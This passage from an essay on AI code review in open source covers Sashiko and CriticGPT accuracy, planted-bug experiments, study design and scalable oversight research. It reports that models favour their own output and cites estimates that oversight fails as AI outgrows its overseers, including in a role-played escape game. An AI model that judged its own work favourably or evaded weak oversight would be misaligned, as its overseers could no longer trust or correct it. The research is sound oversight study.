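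Kernel developers soon disagreed about how accurate Sashiko's reviews were. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*, the memory-management maintainer Andrew Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback, and other maintainers, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, objected. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) reports that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review and that the rate per comment was worse.

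The difference can be large. Suppose 100 reviews contain two comments each, which is close to the average in Exelbierd's data, and 60 of the reviews identify a real bug. Then between 30% and 60% of the 200 comments identify a real bug, depending on whether one or both comments are right in each of those 60 reviews. That leaves at least 40% that don't, far more than 20%. Some of these may still be fair points about something minor, which would partly reconcile the figures.

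Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, wondered whether something besides false alarms was annoying people. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it can report old bugs to someone who only edited nearby code. Exelbierd sorted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews by searching for phrases such as "pre-existing" or "this patch adds".

| What the finding was about | Share of findings |
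|---|---|
| The patch itself | 72% |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% |
| Bugs that were already there | 9% |
| Unclear | 8% |

Most authors never saw a report of an old bug, because 81% of the reviews had none. In the other 19%, old bugs took up 28% of the review on average, and more than three-quarters in a few cases. The same old bug almost never came up twice.

These are probably underestimates. In the comments on LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026), a reader pointed to a review that covered only old problems without identifying them as old, and Exelbierd confirmed that the method would not have counted it. Another commenter, Paul McKenney, said that somebody still needs to fix such bugs, but perhaps not the person who sent the patch, especially a newcomer. A report of an old bug is useful to the kernel, but it gives the contributor extra work that may delay the patch.

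Even a correct warning can mislead. In *Neat* (calvinowens, 2026), a developer says Sashiko found an obvious mistake they should have caught, then proposed confusing fixes, and that they let themselves get confused. The developer had often learned something by working out why a warning was false, but could see why someone short of time would resent having to do so.

The Linux kernel project has kept using AI review. In July, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, joined a dispute over Sashiko. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects". In August, the maintainer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to review patches with Meta's models. He said that several leading models were checking each patch to weed out problems the models had invented, according to *Linux Kernel Drops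 AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

### Errors that break an unwritten rule

Several models are more useful than one only if they make different mistakes. Zietsman (2026) tested this in small experiments where each AI reviewer checked each of five short Python functions five times. Each function had one planted bug.

The first set had five textbook errors, such as getting leap years wrong at the turn of a century, and Claude found them all in every run. In the second set, the code was wrong only according to the rules of a particular trade. For example, one function estimated an interest rate between two known dates by drawing a straight line, whereas bond markets use logarithms. Claude found three of these errors in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs, but it never found the interest-rate error. In all five runs, it instead questioned whether the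 data was sorted and declared the function correct.

Zietsman had to run the second experiment twice because, the first time, each function's description stated the rule, so Claude could compare the code with the description. This mistake suggests that writing the rules down is an easy remedy. Gushchin similarly asked kernel maintainers for short lists of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code, and expects the lists to help Sashiko find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

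In the third experiment, four AI reviewers looked for five more errors of this kind. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found the error.

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" used in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis code in a position the rules forbid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
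| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity charge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex each missed two of the five errors, or 40%. The share that two reviewers both miss is:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Claude and Codex missed the same two errors, so adding Codex to Claude caught no additional errors. If their mistakes had been unrelated, Codex would have missed only 40% of what Claude missed, and 16% of errors would have got past both. Adding Gemini left only one error undetected. Amazon Q, which runs on an older Claude model, found nothing that Claude had missed.

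The problem is probably worse when the same model writes and reviews the code. In all five runs on the fuel function, Claude confidently stated the swapped values as the official aviation rule. If Claude had written that function, it might well have made the same error and then approved it.

Combining models by majority vote could make this worse, even though voting is good at removing findings that one model made up. Only Gemini found the swapped fuel reserves, so a majority vote would have discarded that finding too.

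These experiments are very small, and Zietsman chose the errors to test this hypothesis, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary code. The models also date from early 2026 or before. Many human reviewers wouldn't know the aviation rule either, but a project's maintainers tend to know its unwritten rules, which is how Toub could see that the odd regular expressions in .NET were allowed on purpose. People's mistakes also seem more varied. Zietsman cites a 2025 study of AI-written tests that found models' errors clustered tightly while people's were widely spread. A human reviewer may therefore add more than a second model that catches just as many bugs.

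Models may also be biased towards their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks came from Epoch's work and weren't specific to code review, but the finding is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own code.

### People and AI together

In 2024, OpenAI compared paid human code reviewers, an AI reviewer called CriticGPT, and human reviewers who had CriticGPT's help. OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had just found it. Raters then compared different critiques of the same code, and OpenAI trained the model on their preferences.

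CriticGPT alone caught more bugs than people alone, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was filtering out the model's mistakes. In an experiment from the same year, Tufano and colleagues found that GPT-4's review didn't help developers find more bugs. Both studies used old models and reviewers who didn't maintain the code.

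More recent evidence from the kernel suggests that people often don't get as far as filtering. In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) collected a month of Sashiko's emails and found that 21.2% got a reply and 9.3% got confirmation of a bug. The other reports weren't necessarily wrong. Syzbot, which reports crashes found by automated testing, got replies to only 19.5% of its emails, and more than half of all kernel patches in the past year got no response. Wu and colleagues also cite an evaluation that judged 16 of 48 AI reviews incorrect, so maintainers can't assume a review is right.

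To make the reports easier to judge, they built ReproCue, which tries to write a program that triggers the reported bug. It first used 317 successful reproductions of old bugs to learn which steps each part of the kernel usually requires. One agent then writes the program while another sets up a suitable version of the kernel. The average attempt took 73 minutes and cost 21 cents.

ReproCue triggered the reported bug for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reviews. The researchers sent the 49 programs that triggered the bugs to the kernel's mailing lists. Maintainers replied to 35 and confirmed 34, or 69.4% of the 49 sent, compared with 9.3% for Sashiko's emails alone.

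This comparison exaggerates the effect of the programs, because the researchers sent a second email only after showing that the bug was real. Maintainers confirmed 34% of all 100 reviews, which is still more than three times the usual rate. A second message about the same bug may also have helped. Even so, the result fits what happened at curl, where the team confirmed a serious flaw within hours because the report included a way to reproduce it.

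A working demonstration can also settle arguments. In one case, a patch moved a line of code from inside a loop to just before it, so the line ran even when the loop had nothing to process, and could crash the kernel. People disputed an AI reviewer's warning about this until somebody wrote a program that created that situation. The discussion took about 50 hours, and ReproCue later produced a demonstration in about one hour.

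But an AI reviewer's warning prevents a bug only if someone acts on it in time. Sashiko reported that one patch used memory after releasing it, and maintainers had already merged the patch by the time ReproCue demonstrated the bug. Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs in its test, but the share prevented would be that high only if maintainers acted on every correct report.

### When a maintainer approves because an agent did

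Maintainers can also trust an AI reviewer too much. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly based only on a coding agent's approval, and that this harms code quality. This is one maintainer's impression, since GitHub doesn't record who read the code. At He and colleagues' company, written human comments became rarer as AI reviews spread, though one may not have caused the other.

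An AI reviewer's approval is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose 30 of 100 submissions are defective, and the AI reviewer flags 54% of the defective submissions and 20% of the sound ones. It will pass about 14 defective submissions and 56 sound ones, so about 20% of the submissions it passes are defective. Its approval therefore lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 20%, which is not enough to justify merging a submission without reading it.

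How much a project loses by relying on an AI reviewer depends on how much checking people give up. If people catch 70% of defects and the AI catches 54% of the rest, together they catch 86%. If the AI catches 54% of all defects and maintainers approve whatever it approves, the catch rate drops to 54%, below the 70% that people caught without it. Maintainers who read only the lines the AI has flagged would do little better, and the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment mostly read this way.

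Projects can let AI reviewers hold back changes but not approve them. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* describes trials of an AI reviewer called CodeRabbit in several parts of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Contributors get comments without waiting for a maintainer, and one project labels pull requests with unresolved AI comments. Feedback has been mostly positive after some tuning, although Kubernetes gives no figures on bugs caught.

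At DataFusion, Lamb now tries to review approved pull requests before they are merged, and asks for changes far more often than before. This restores a human check, but an experienced maintainer has to read code that somebody else has supposedly already reviewed.

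## What can a natural experiment like this establish?

Lamb's second look at approved pull requests probably keeps some defects out of DataFusion, but nobody can see how the project would have done without it. Many claims about reviewing AI-written code have this problem. To tell whether reviewers catch fewer errors because AI wrote the code, we would need to know what the same reviewers would have caught if a person had written it. A natural experiment can provide an estimate if events happen to create two suitable groups.

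In *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) explain why Snow's cholera study worked. Each house's water company was essentially random, so the two groups of households were alike in other ways. It was also clear which households had the cleaner water. A sound natural experiment needs nearly random assignment, a known treatment and a comparable group.

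*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment more broadly, as any event outside researchers' control that exposes some people to something more than others. These events fall on a spectrum, with nearly random assignment, as in Snow's study, at one end. The arrival of coding agents meets this definition but is far from that end.

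De Vocht and colleagues recommend describing the randomised trial that researchers would have liked to run, then listing how the real situation differs. In the ideal trial here, researchers would randomly assign each task to a person or an agent. The same reviewers would judge all the results, and experts would later check every change for defects. Open source differs from this trial in how tasks are assigned, who reviews the results, and how changes are checked later.

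### How open source differs from a randomised trial

Contributors choose whether to use AI. At the company with the output target, He and colleagues found that early adopters were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers even before they adopted AI. If the strongest developers adopt AI first, AI-written code will look better than it would if everyone used AI. But it will look worse in projects where careless newcomers send most of the AI-written code. The direction of this bias across open source as a whole is unknown.

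Much AI use is also hidden, so researchers often don't know who got the treatment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) labels a change "pure-human" if it has no declared sign of AI. A manual check of 150 pull requests found only three where the method had missed a sign, but that check can't find AI use that left no trace. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for disclosures of AI use in 19 projects. In 2026, the median mainstream scientific Python project had disclosures on 4.56% of its pull requests, and the median quantum computing project on 0.43%. All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, compared with three of the eleven quantum ones, so the gap may reflect the rules more than how much AI people use. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

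Hidden AI use usually makes human-written and AI-written changes look more alike. Suppose 10% of human-written changes and 20% of AI-written ones are defective. If a quarter of the supposedly human changes are really AI-written, 12.5% of that group will be defective, and the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5. The distortion is worse if careless people are more likely to hide their AI use. If half of the hidden AI-written changes are defective, the supposedly human group will have a defect rate of 20%, and the gap will disappear.

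Agents also get different tasks than people do. Easier work, such as the bounded tasks given to the .NET team's agent, makes an agent's code look better. It probably also makes reviewers look better at checking the code, since errors are easier to spot in a small, well-defined change. Giving agents the messy jobs nobody wants would bias the results the other way. Comparing bug fixes only with other bug fixes helps a little, but one bug fix can be much harder than another.

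Models change within months, so a year of data mixes several generations. If newer models write better code, the average makes current AI-written code look worse than it is. The average could overstate or understate the current catch rate, because a better model may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot.

Separating the effects of different model generations is difficult even with good records. He and colleagues tried to estimate how three model releases had affected developers' output at the company. As a check, they also tested August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. AI use was rising steeply throughout, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

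Defects can take months to surface, and people find them only where they look. AI-written code is newer on average, so its defects have had less time to appear, which makes it look better. The comparison of follow-up fixes within projects avoided this problem by tracking every merge for the same 30 days. But if developers watch agents' code more closely after merging it, they will find more of its defects and it will look worse, so the net direction of the bias is unknown.

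Finding a comparable group is hard too. The AIDev dataset covers 116,211 repositories, but in *Will It Survive?* Rahman and colleagues found only 816 with pull requests from both agents and people. After further checks, they could compare 1,470 merged agent pull requests with 1,332 human ones. That is a tiny part of the dataset, in large part because it has only 6,618 human pull requests. Projects with both kinds may be unusual, and nobody knows whether they favour agents or people.

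The same people review all of a project's code, so AI-written pull requests can also affect the review of human-written code, which makes it a flawed control group. Suppose AI-written pull requests overload the reviewers, and their catch rate falls from 70% to 60% for all code. Comparing AI-written and human-written changes would show no difference, although reviewers now miss a third more defects than before. At the company, human-written changes also got less review as volume grew. To detect this kind of harm, researchers have to compare reviewers who received more work with reviewers who didn't.

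### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is a common method for such comparisons. It takes the change in a group that received a treatment and subtracts the change in a group that didn't. Suppose one project starts using a coding agent and another doesn't, and we count the reviews each project's maintainers do each month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that adopts the agent | 40 | 60 | +20 |
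| Project that does not | 30 | 36 | +6 |

effect of the agent = 20 − 6 = 14 extra reviews a month

A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 20 to the agent. Comparing the two projects only afterwards would give 24, but a difference of 10 existed before the agent arrived. Subtracting one project's change from the other's removes the effect of any constant difference between the projects and of anything that affected both equally.

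The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first project would also have gained six reviews a month without the agent. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the treatment. This check cannot rule out other changes that happen at the same time as the treatment. For instance, a project may adopt an agent, or an AI policy, just as its maintainers start working differently for other reasons.

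The estimate also depends on whether "parallel" means growing by the same number or by the same percentage. The second project's reviews grew by six, or 20%. If the first project's reviews would also have grown by 20% without the agent, they would have reached 48, and the agent's effect would be 12 instead of 14. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't on another, and questions whether difference-in-differences should count as quasi-experimental. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) advises researchers to justify their choice of scale and to show how much their results depend on the parallel trends assumption.

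The method of calculation can affect the result as much as the assumption does. In the company study, one standard method estimated that starting to use AI raised a developer's monthly output by 42%. A version designed for people who adopt at different times gave about 14%, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. think this version attributes some of AI's effect to general changes over time, but the true figure remains uncertain.

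### Workload, code quality and merge rates

When GitHub released Copilot in 2021, the tool suggested code as developers worked and officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in seven others, such as Java and C++. The data covered 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors from July 2020 to July 2022. This is closer to Snow's study than comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't, because developers didn't choose which languages Copilot supported. But the researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, and the languages' communities may have been changing for other reasons.

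After the release, the most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits than expected from the comparison group and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, or about ten more a year each. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The results suggest that experienced developers gave up some of their own work to check other people's. The fall in commits is well supported, with a 95% interval of 10% to 28%, but the rise in reviews is less certain, because its interval runs from a 1% fall to a 14% rise.

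Xu and colleagues also found 2.4% more rework for a given number of pull requests. Rework here means commits added to a pull request after its author submitted it. They treat the increase as a sign that the submitted code was worse, but it could also mean that reviewers had become stricter and were catching more problems.

A second study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), examined 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. The researchers identified these projects by the Cursor settings files in their repositories and matched them with 1,380 projects that had no such files but used the same languages and had been similarly active in earlier months. Adopting projects added much more code for the first two months, then returned to roughly their earlier pace. Warnings from static analysis tools rose by 30% and code complexity,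 a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%, and these increases lasted longer than the faster pace.

Much of the rise in warnings and complexity came from having more code. After the researchers adjusted for each project's size and growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Projects chose to adopt Cursor, and those that saved its settings may have been unusually keen or careful, so the estimates could be too high or too low. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools without leaving a trace, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. Consistent with this, the estimates were somewhat larger among projects with no visible sign of another AI tool. The median adopting project had only three contributors, so the study provides little evidence about maintainers who review code from strangers.

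It is harder to find a comparison group when studying the effect of AI as a whole. When Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol, researchers could compare it with England, which had no such policy. AI tools reached open-source projects everywhere at about the same time, so Afroz and colleagues had to compare their 294 projects with a projection based on those projects' own past.

The 18.18% shortfall in one-time contributors' merge rate is about nine percentage points, from roughly 50% to 41%. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect on pull requests, which is reassuring, but they did find one on issues (bug reports and requests), so trends in issues had been shifting before 2025.

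The projections don't fit together very well, though. The merge rate for repeat contributors was 3.45% below its projection, but the rate for all contributors was only 1.06% below. The balance between the two groups hardly changed, so the overall shortfall should have been larger than the smaller of the two groups' shortfalls. Differences in how the researchers averaged across projects might explain this, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the 18.18% as approximate.

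These studies measure workload, merging and code quality, but not catch rates. A lower merge rate can't replace that measure, because it could result from either worse code or stricter reviewers. More sophisticated statistics won't solve this, because difference-in-differences can only estimate changes in measured outcomes.

### A study that could measure the catch rate

Researchers could measure the catch rate by planting known defects in changes sent to projects that had agreed to take part. The defects would have to be harmless, such as a wrong total in a rarely used report, and unable to destroy data or let in an attacker. Maintainers would review the changes in their normal queue, but accepted ones would go into a separate copy of the project. Someone outside the review would keep a list of the defects and remove each defect after the maintainer's decision. No version could be released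 until every defect was gone.

About half of the changes should contain no planted defect. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the study couldn't measure how often reviewers reject good changes. Each maintainer would review both human-written and AI-written changes, so a reviewer's strictness would affect both groups equally. The researchers would randomize three things.

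| Set at random | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or an agent does the task | Do reviewers catch fewer errors in AI-written code? |
| Whether the label names a person or an agent | Does believing that AI wrote the code change how well they check it? |
| Whether the reviewer has a light or a heavy week | How far does the catch rate fall when more work arrives? |

Randomising the labels would require maintainers to agree in advance that some would be false. Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft, *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, did this. Three of its four pieces of code contained two to four planted bugs, but the only AI-written piece had none, so the experiment tested the effect of the label and not the code. The blind test of maintainers on three Python projects used real AI patches, but it had no list of which patches were defective.

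Researchers who plant the same error in a person's code and an agent's code can learn whether reviewers read the two equally well, but not whether agents' own mistakes are harder to spot than people's. To test that, they could give people and agents the same tasks, run extra tests that neither had seen, and send reviewers some of the changes that failed. The errors would then be natural, and the researchers would already know about them.

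The study would need several hundred reviews of defective changes. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of defects in human-written code and 60% in AI-written code. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If c₁ and c₂ are the two catch rates, the approximate number of reviews is:

reviews per group = 7.85 × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

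The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements. With these catch rates, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353. A slightly more exact version gives 356, so 360 reviews per group is a reasonable target. Detecting a smaller difference would take far more reviews.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Defective changes reviewed per group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 70% and 60% | about 360 |
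| 70% and 65% | about 1,380 |

If half the changes are sound, a study with two groups of 360 defective changes needs 1,440 reviews. At 30 to 60 minutes each, that is 720 to 1,440 hours of work. Forty maintainers could do it in twelve weeks with three reviews a week each, though the heavy weeks would need extra pull requests.

The formula assumes the reviews are independent, so the researchers would need many different defects. If they reused one defect 360 times, they would mainly learn how easy that defect is to spot. They would need about four times as many reviews to find out whether a heavy week lowers the catch rate by ten points more for AI-written code than for human-written code, because that comparison is a difference-in-differences and each of its four groups adds uncertainty.

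Maintainers who know that some changes contain planted defects will probably look harder than usual, as reviewers did when Braz and colleagues asked them to look for security problems. Spreading the defects over several months would help, but catch rates would probably still be higher than in ordinary review. The difference in catch rates between human-written and AI-written code should be more reliable, since reviewers would be equally alert for both.

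The hardest part may be finding people to write the human half of the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it compared developers' speed with and without AI. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. In a review study, the people still willing to write code by hand might be unusually careful, or out of practice with newer tools. Researchers could use changes from before AI coding tools existed, but maintainers might recognise them. Projects that volunteer would also tend to have time to spare, so their catch rates may be higher than at a project with 500 pull requests waiting.

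## What does this imply for scalable oversight?

Until somebody runs such a study, anyone studying scalable oversight through open source has to rely on the decisions maintainers have already made. Those decisions are most relevant to the premise behind much of the research that checking work is easier than producing it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku to illustrate the premise that an answer can be easier to check than to find. Solving a puzzle means trying many numbers, but checking a finished grid is trivial. In December 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used the same idea to defend a plan for AI safety in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that if people can evaluate research more easily than they can do it, they can leave most safety research to AI and spend their time evaluating the results.

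One of Leike's examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual share, would agree 62.5% of the time.

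For code, the premise holds well once somebody has pointed to a bug. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. The curl team confirmed its most serious flaw of the year within hours because the report included a way to reproduce it. One failing input is enough to show that code is wrong, but a maintainer deciding whether to merge a pull request has a task closer to showing that the code is right, which requires ruling out failure on every input.

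The reviewer also has to understand the code first. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that people who write code come to understand it as they go, while a reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning and then compare the code with it. Leike concedes that if code is too risky to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Even where checking a change is easier than writing it by hand, that helps less than it used to. If a change takes ten hours to write and one hour to review, one reviewer can keep up with ten programmers. But if an agent cuts the writing time to ten minutes, one contributor can submit six changes an hour and keep six reviewers busy. Review is still faster than writing by hand, but reviewers now have to keep up with contributors who use agents. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) describes this as the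 effort of producing contributions falling faster than the effort of assessing them.

### When the supervisor knows less than the system

Much scalable oversight research concerns a harder problem, in which the supervisor couldn't do the work themselves. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this in 2021, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the two groups' abilities. The experts can see mistakes that the ordinary people miss, but nobody could do this for a system better than every human.

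Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions on specialised subjects or questions about a 5,000-word story. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

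One of the field's best-known experiments used a time limit to simulate a lack of ability. The researchers allowed only five minutes for the story questions, which anyone fluent in English with a college education could have answered after 15 to 30 minutes of reading. They also excluded one participant from each task who had done too well without help.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam results and found that people who asked the assistant more than one question were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that some of the gain arose simply because people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the assistant. For example, if a person knows 40% of the answers and the assistant gets 75% of all questions right, the person can answer that 40%, accept the assistant's answers to the rest, and score 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%.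 That is 10 percentage points better than the assistant, although the person hasn't evaluated any of its answers. The gain disappears once the assistant can correctly answer every question the person can.

In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues told people that the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the two methods they tested helped overall. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when those answers were wrong.

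Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a more developed method. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. It should work if false claims are harder to defend than true ones against an opponent who can expose them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't improve.

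After the debate, the judges were still only about eight points more accurate than chance. They had started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half of them held a false belief about the topic. AI judges weaker than the debaters got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, from 85% to 79%. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges do better when two models work through their disagreements together, but stronger judges do slightly better with debate.

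*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the people in the experiments who had a single adviser. A maintainer reading an agent's pull request is in that position too, since the code, the description and the tests often all come from the same agent. An AI reviewer such as Sashiko or CriticGPT can act as an opposing adviser, unless it has the same blind spots as the agent. But the experiments assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, while coding agents usually try to be right, so the comparison probably makes ordinary code review look worse than it is.

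Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight holds up as the supervised system outgrows its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as overseer, and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the other side's is H:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

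The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 9% when the other side is 400 points ahead. The researchers also considered chains, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. A chain works only if every step does. The table shows their estimates for supervising a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps.

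| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret villain in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Inspecting code | 10.0% |
| Role-played attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the figure for debate should be compared with 50%. The chances of successful oversight generally fell further as the gap grew. The exact percentages matter less than this downward trend, because the games are much simpler than real work and the general scores came from a public leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer.

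### Too little time or too little knowledge

A reviewer can miss a defect because they didn't have time to find it or because they wouldn't have recognised it anyway. A rough formula separates the two:

catch rate = share of defects the reviewer could recognise × share of those the reviewer gets to

The table uses invented values.

| Reviewer | Could recognise | Gets to | Catch rate | Catch rate with unlimited time |
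|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of time | 90% | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| Short of knowledge | 50% | 90% | 45% | 50% |

Both reviewers catch 45% of defects, but only the one who is short of time would benefit much from a smaller queue.

Maintainers mostly lack time, not expertise. They usually know their code better than the people who submit changes to it, and certainly better than a stranger using a chatbot. The errors that got past them tend not to come from a lack of knowledge. Levin had written the file behind the tools used in the Linux 6.15 patch, and the author of Cloudflare's login library had thought a lot about the check that was missing from it. The maintainers who accepted useless performance changes knew how to measure speed. Attention is also part of the problem, since an expert with enough time can still fail to look in the right place.

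People supervising an AI that surpasses them would lack knowledge, so evidence about reviewers who know more than the AI may not apply to them. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled it when it was right or followed it when it was wrong. A maintainer who improves an agent's code today could therefore make a much better agent's code worse. *READY or Not* (2026) adds that requiring human oversight can give false assurance if the reviewers can't do the checking.

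Maintainers who lack the time to review code can also lose the knowledge they need to review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Maintainers who approve code they haven't read will gradually know less about their own projects, and newcomers who never write code by hand may not be able to replace them.

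### A warning or a staffing problem?

Leike argues that if people struggle to supervise today's AI, they should worry more about supervising future systems, but that success today would prove little. On this view, the errors that maintainers miss are a warning. Maintainers know the code, can usually run it, can question the contributor and seldom deal with anyone who means harm, yet faulty code still gets through. People supervising a more capable system would lack several of these advantages.

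The opposing view is that open source has too few reviewers. DataFusion had 500 open pull requests and few people who understood the system. Those people would probably catch more if they had more time, and their backlog isn't evidence of what happens when no one is able to evaluate an AI's work. A company supervising a very powerful AI could also pay twenty experts to spend a month on one decision.

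Wealthy organisations have this problem too, so a lack of money doesn't seem to be the only cause. His and his colleagues' company paid its reviewers and could have hired more, but it still let many more changes skip human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

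The same paper measured review in more than 2,000 public repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with signs of AI use as reviewers had written in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew to 2.8 times what it had been. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The comment and output figures cover different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where careful attention stayed about the same while the amount of code grew.

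Understaffing is therefore probably the right explanation, but it isn't limited to volunteers. Organisations that could have paid for more review have often chosen to produce more code instead. This is a serious warning that people may not devote enough effort to supervising AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could supervise a system that knows more than they do, because few of the known misses came from a lack of knowledge. The paper also reports no known case of an AI company documenting its use of debate or a similar method in production, so for now even the best-resourced overseers depend on something like code review.

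### What effort, reputation and readable code can tell a supervisor

Lamb used to treat the work of opening a pull request as evidence that its author cared about DataFusion. Suppose half of all contributors are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones write a thorough explanation. A reviewer who sees a thorough explanation can then be 80% sure that the contributor was careful. If AI lets 95% of both groups produce one, the reviewer can be only 50% sure, the same as without the explanation.

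Open source provides good evidence that reviewers can't reliably judge a contribution by its appearance. Slop pull requests were the same size as ordinary ones, and fake vulnerability reports looked professional. This applies directly to supervising AI, since a capable model can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Supervisors need evidence that is easier to produce for correct work than for incorrect work, such as a program that triggers a reported bug.

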